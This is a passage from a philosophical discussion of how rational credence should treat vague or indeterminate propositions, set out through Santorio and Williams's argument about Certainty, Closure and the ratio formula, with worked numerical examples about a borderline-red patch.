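Her new credence in A is 0.36 + 0.64 × ½ = 0.68, and her credence in "A and not A" is 0.32. The updated credence function is always a weighted average of evaluation functions, so a coherent agent stays coherent after updating. If the only values are 0 and 1, the procedure gives the same credences as the ratio formula.

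This violates Identity, because she has learned A but is only 0.68 confident of it. Santorio and Williams call it extraordinarily implausible to reject Identity across the board. Identity follows from two principles that seem safe: that A entails A, and that one should be certain, given A, of whatever A entails.

Other results are also odd. If she is certain that A is a gap, learning A leaves her credence in it at ½. Williams notes that A is then probabilistically independent of itself, so by the usual test A is no evidence for A. If she is unsure whether A is a gap, learning A a second time raises her credence from 0.68 to 0.77, and learning it a third time raises it to 0.85. These increases make sense if three independent witnesses have told her that Patchy is red, but not if one witness has repeated himself.

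Williams reports that Milne defended the same weighting with conditional bets, which a bookie calls off if the condition fails. In this version, the bookie calls off half the bet if the condition is half true. Suppose the agent pays q for a £1 bet on A, conditional on A. Her average gain is zero if

0.2(1 − q) + 0.7 × ½ × (½ − q) = 0, so q = 0.375/0.55 = 0.68.

As Milne stresses, the argument depends on this way of settling the bets. The fair price is 1 if the bookie calls off the bet whenever A is less than fully true, but 0.55/0.9 ≈ 0.61 if he calls it off only when A is false. So conditional credence, like credence in a gap, depends on a payout rule.

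The methods compare as follows for Patchy:

| Gap value and method | Credence in A | Credence in A after learning A | Credence in "determinately A" after learning A | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ratio formula | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| ½, ratio formula | 0.55 | 1 | 0.36 | Closure |
| ½, Williams's weighting | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.36 | Identity |
| 1, ratio formula | 0.9 | 1 | 0.22 | Certainty |
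| none: classical credences, with the 0.7 split evenly | 0.55 | 1 | 0.36 | Certainty |

### Learning only what is determinate

A defender of intermediate credence can keep Identity and Certainty by denying that anyone ever learns a proposition like A, "Patchy is red", as her total evidence. Suppose the agent can learn only that Patchy is determinately red, that it is determinately not red, or that A is a gap. With a gap value of ½, her credence in A will then become 1, 0 or ½. Her probabilities for these results are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so her expected future credence is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.55, which equals her present credence. The proof assumes that she could learn A in every case that contributes to her confidence in it, but she is 0.55 confident of A and only 0.2 confident that she will ever learn it.

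Santorio and Williams credit Caie with a result that makes this option precise. Given the standard classical assumptions about credence, Certainty is equivalent to the claim that every learnable proposition is the same proposition as the claim that it is determinately true.

One could also allow people to learn vague propositions but restrict the ratio formula to determinate ones. Learning A could then raise the agent's credence in "determinately A" to 1, even if it was only 0.2 before and her credence in A was 0.55. Bound is the premise that fails, since it follows from the ratio formula and the principle that a conjunction is never more credible than its parts. Santorio and Williams say that this option still needs a philosophical justification. One might come from *Fine-Grained Evidence*, where Yablo (2026) argues that learning E should sometimes change our credences conditional on E,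 because we may also change our minds about what makes E true. A good look at Patchy could persuade the agent that it is not only red but clearly red. But Certainty requires this change every time she learns something vague, even from a poor look.

Santorio and Williams note that the restriction to determinate evidence is highly controversial. Andrew Bacon, for example, holds that what we learn from perception, reflection and testimony is inexact and may be vague. Suppose a friend who has seen Patchy tells the agent that it is red, and she trusts him completely. She should become more confident of the redder shades without ruling out every borderline one. Let her divide the 0.7 as follows, where the second column is her credence in A given the shade:

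| Patchy's shade | Credence in A given the shade | Before | After learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear red | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| in between, nearer red | ¾ | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| in between, midway | ½ | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| in between, nearer orange | ¼ | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| clear orange | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Bacon's approach keeps classical probability, and on it vague evidence affects an agent's opinions about precise matters in this way. Williams's weighting gives the same figures for the shades and differs from Bacon's approach only over A. But Field's agent would become certain that Patchy is a clear red, which is more than the friend's remark supports.

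Someone who thinks that all evidence is determinate can reply that the agent learned only that her friend *said* that Patchy is red. She would then need a view about how likely he is to say this of each shade, and she could use the credences in the second column. This reply works well for testimony but is less convincing for perception. If she glimpses Patchy herself, her evidence may be that it looked reddish, and "looked reddish" has borderline cases too.

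### Near certainty

Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of anything except a logical truth. If so, nobody learns that Patchy is red with certainty, and Closure fails for an unrelated reason. Santorio and Williams answer with a version of the proof in which learning A only brings the agent's credence in A close to 1. They use Richard Jeffrey's rule, which changes the credence in A and leaves all credences conditional on A and on not-A unchanged. If "close" means within ε, an agent who is nearly certain that A is a gap must have a credence in A within 3ε of 0. With ε = 0.01, that is at most 0.03. Avoiding this conclusion requires denying that evidence can make an agent even nearly certain of a vague proposition in this way.

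A different worry is that Certainty itself is slightly too strong. Someone walking along a row of roses that change gradually from red to orange might at some point still be certain that a rose is red but slightly doubt that it is determinately red. Santorio and Williams therefore weaken the premise, so that someone certain of A need only be nearly certain that A is determinate. This barely changes the conclusion. Suppose that learning A must take the agent's credence in "determinately A" to at least 0.95. By the ratio formula, her present credence in "determinately A" is then at least 0.95 × B(A). Since that credence is 0.2, B(A) can be at most 0.21. If her credence in A were 0.55, she would have to be willing to say, after learning A, "Patchy is certainly red, but it is probably not determinately red".

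### Gaps in whether something is a gap

A more serious objection to Certainty comes from higher-order indeterminacy, where it is indeterminate whether a proposition is a gap. A rose might be determinately red without being determinately determinately red. It would then seem appropriate to be certain that the rose is red but not that it is determinately red, since "the rose is determinately red" would itself be a gap.

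Santorio and Williams doubt that anyone could be certain of having found such a rose. They also offer a version of the proof that uses a weaker notion of determinacy. A proposition is weakly determinate if, for example, it is true to at least degree ¾, or on at least three quarters of the acceptable lines. The new premise is that someone certain of A must be certain that A is weakly determinate, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If the second column of the table of shades gives degrees of truth, the agent's credence that A is weakly determinate is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Her credence in A can then be at most 0.4, whereas Smith's formula gives 0.55. If she knows that Patchy is exactly midway, her credence in A must be 0.

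The objection can return at this level because Certainty applies repeatedly. Someone certain of A must be certain that A is determinate, then that it is determinate that A is determinate, and so on without end. If no vague proposition is determinate at every level, nobody is permitted to be certain of one. The same problem arises for weak determinacy. Santorio and Williams concede that on Timothy Williamson's best-known models of higher-order vagueness, no vague proposition is weakly determinate at every level, though they say natural variants of the models avoid this.

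Higher-order indeterminacy can undermine this argument for rejectionism without undermining rejectionism itself. Suppose that P, the classical function from which Field builds the agent's credences, gives 0.2 to "determinately A" but only 0.15 to "determinately determinately A", contrary to Field's assumption that the two are equivalent. The agent's credence is then 0.2 in A and 0.15 in "determinately A". After learning A, she has credence 1 in A and 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 in "determinately A", so Certainty fails. But if she is certain that A is a gap, P gives 0 to "determinately A", so her credence in A is still 0, as rejectionism requires.

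Higher-order indeterminacy is also less help with gaps that don't come from vagueness. Santorio and Williams find it natural for vague words but very unnatural for the open future and personal identity, where credence 0 is hardest to accept.

### The same proof for "must" and "if"

The proof applies to any two propositions A and C such that being certain of A requires being certain of C, whether or not they concern determinacy. Its conclusion is that C is at least as credible as A, which is plainly false for some pairs. For example, someone who is certain that it is raining should be certain that it must be raining. But someone who is half confident that it is raining, and knows that she doesn't know whether it is, should have a credence of about 0 that it *must* be.

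Conditionals give another example. Let A be "the die will land even" and let C be "if the die lands below 4, it will land even". Someone who is certain of A, but has no idea which even number will come up, should be certain of C. The proof then implies that someone with no information about the roll should have a credence of at least ½ in C, since that is their credence in A. But the right credence in C is ⅓, because only one of 1, 2 and 3 is even. Santorio and Williams compare their argument to David Lewis's result about conditionals and to the many later "triviality results", which derive absurd conclusions from natural principles about "if", "must" and "probably".

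For "must" and "if", Santorio and Williams expect that either Closure or the ratio formula is at fault. A person who learns that it is raining also learns something about her own state of knowledge, which is why "it must be raining" becomes certain at the same time. This explanation does not apply to "determinately", which does not describe anyone's knowledge unless one is an epistemicist. Learning that Patchy is red does not change how red Patchy is. Santorio and Williams leave open whether the problem for "determinately" has the same solution as the problem for "must" and "if".

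For the open future, the passage of time offers a better explanation. Suppose that at noon a passenger is 0.9 confident that she will catch her train, and certain that nothing has settled the matter yet. In the evening she learns that she caught it, and becomes certain that this is now determinate. That is no objection to her credence at noon, because she was then also 0.9 confident that by evening it would be determinate that she had caught the train. In the evening she is certain that she caught it and still certain that it was indeterminate at noon whether she would, so Certainty is false if "determinate" means "determinate at noon".

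Santorio and Williams also allow conditional credence to mean credence on a supposition, which removes the delay. The passenger can suppose at noon that she will catch the train. If she thinks the future is open, she can do so without supposing that anything has already settled the matter. Her credences on that supposition violate Certainty, even if anyone who was really certain at noon would have to think the matter settled. She has no such reply with Patchy, because waiting does not settle whether a borderline patch is red.
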